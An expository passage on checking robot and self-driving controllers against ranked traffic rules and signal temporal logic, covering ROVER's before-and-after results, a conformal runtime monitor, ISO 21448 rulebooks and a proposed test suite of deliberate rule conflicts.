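Regulators often can't inspect a robot's software, so *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only recorded runs. A regulator writes rules in signal temporal logic (STL), scores 100 runs against each rule, and reports how often the robot kept the rule, its average score, its worst violation and the average size of its violations. A safety score combines these results, weighted by importance, and the developers use the feedback to retrain the policy.

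Sakano and colleagues tried this on a policy that plays a Mario Kart game and on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot:

| Task | Rule | Runs that kept it before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | stay below the speed limit | 30% | 83% |
| Racing | return to the track promptly | 8% | 99% |
| Racing | don't accelerate in sharp turns | 87% | 95% |
| Robot | avoid long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% |
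| Robot | reach the goal in time | 18% | 54% |
| Robot | don't linger near obstacles | 45% | 67% |

The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. (The abstract gives 43.8, apparently because a caption lists the gain for sharp turns as 53 points instead of 27.) The remaining failures were not always milder. The one run that still broke the track rule did so as badly as the worst run before retraining, and the average violation of the acceleration rule grew.

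ROVER shows which rules a policy breaks, but not whether it had to break them. After retraining, the robot still took long, sharp turns in 64% of runs and missed its deadline in 46%. Turning more gently might have taken more time, or a better policy might have kept both rules. To find out, one would have to compare the robot's runs with the best achievable run, which ROVER doesn't do. Sakano and colleagues also leave rare events and the coverage of situations to other methods.

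### Monitoring a controller in use

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a runtime monitor that uses conformal prediction to put a margin of error around the predicted trajectory. The monitor calculates the lowest robustness of any trajectory within that margin and triggers a safety override if the value is negative. Engineers can widen the margin to allow for moderate differences between test conditions and real ones.

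Such a monitor would also override a car that is right to leave its lane. When rules conflict, the monitor should intervene only if another available plan ranks higher or the car needs to switch to its fallback. The car could also log the alternatives it considered and optimality gaps like those from Wongpiromsarn's algorithm. Investigators could then check each violation with a slower, more thorough planner. They could also find unforeseen conflicts in the logs.

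### Rulebooks in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though a vehicle works as designed, such as a poor choice by its planner in a situation the designers overlooked. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards. The SOTIF process starts with a functional specification, which describes what the vehicle should do. Verification then deals mainly with known dangerous scenarios, and validation mainly with unknown ones.

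Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2021) propose a rulebook as the functional specification for a car's planner in *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*. They worked from a preliminary version of the standard, published in 2019. They note that Singapore's technical reference for automated vehicles already recommends ranking the rules and choosing the minimum violation when traffic laws conflict.

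Engineers can test a rulebook before they write any driving software. Collin and colleagues rank three rules: keep clear of objects, stay in the lane, and reach the goal as soon as possible. For a car behind a parked vehicle, the best trajectory under this ranking passes within the lane if the lane is wide, but stops and never moves again if the lane is narrow. If the designers don't want the car to stay stopped, they have found a mistake in the specification. They can fix it by, for example, allowing less clearance at low speed.

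Collin and colleagues suggest that a trajectory might pass verification if it breaks neither of the top two rules. This test works only when some plan can keep both. If an obstacle appears so late that the car must either come too close to it or leave its lane, every trajectory fails, including the best one. Verifying a trajectory in such a scene requires comparing it with the best achievable plan.

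A rulebook helps engineers notice problems during validation, before anyone is hurt. If a car often comes too close to other objects, its scores will show this long before it has a serious incident. Engineers can then look for more scenes that test the same rule. Collin and colleagues add that rulebooks alone can't demonstrate safety.

### A test suite of deliberate conflicts

Chang and colleagues chose their 200 common scenes to cover many combinations of manoeuvres and positions. Every combination they considered differs from a chosen one in at most two features. That is good coverage of traffic, but a suite for testing priorities should instead cover the pairs of rules that can conflict. It should include several kinds of scene for each pair:

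| Scene | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Two rules conflict, and the best plan is known | the controller gives up the wrong rule |
| The same scene with enough room to keep both | the controller breaks a rule out of habit |
| Keeping the higher rule requires a very large violation of the lower one | the controller trades the rules off instead of ranking them |
| No plan can avoid a crash | the controller doesn't brake, because the rule is already broken |
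| The conflict ends halfway through | the controller doesn't return to the original rule |
| Only an early decision prevents the conflict | the controller looks too short a distance ahead |
| The brakes are weaker than usual | the controller relies on plans that are no longer possible |

A dozen groups of rules form 66 pairs, so testing each pair in seven scenes, with 30 variations of each scene, would take 13,860 runs. At Chang and colleagues' 20 seconds per run, that is about 77 hours of simulation, or less than a day on four computers. Engineers can leave out pairs that will never conflict, but they should record why. They should also test conflicts among three or more rules, especially ones from accident reports, because a controller that handles every pair correctly may still fail when several rules conflict.

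Each scene needs a reference result, including a lower bound on what any plan could achieve. It helps to keep many of the scenes simple, because this bound may be impossible to calculate for a busy junction. In the lane example, it follows from the widths of the lane and the vehicles. The developers shouldn't see all the scenes in advance, because they could then train a policy that passes them without having learned the ranking.
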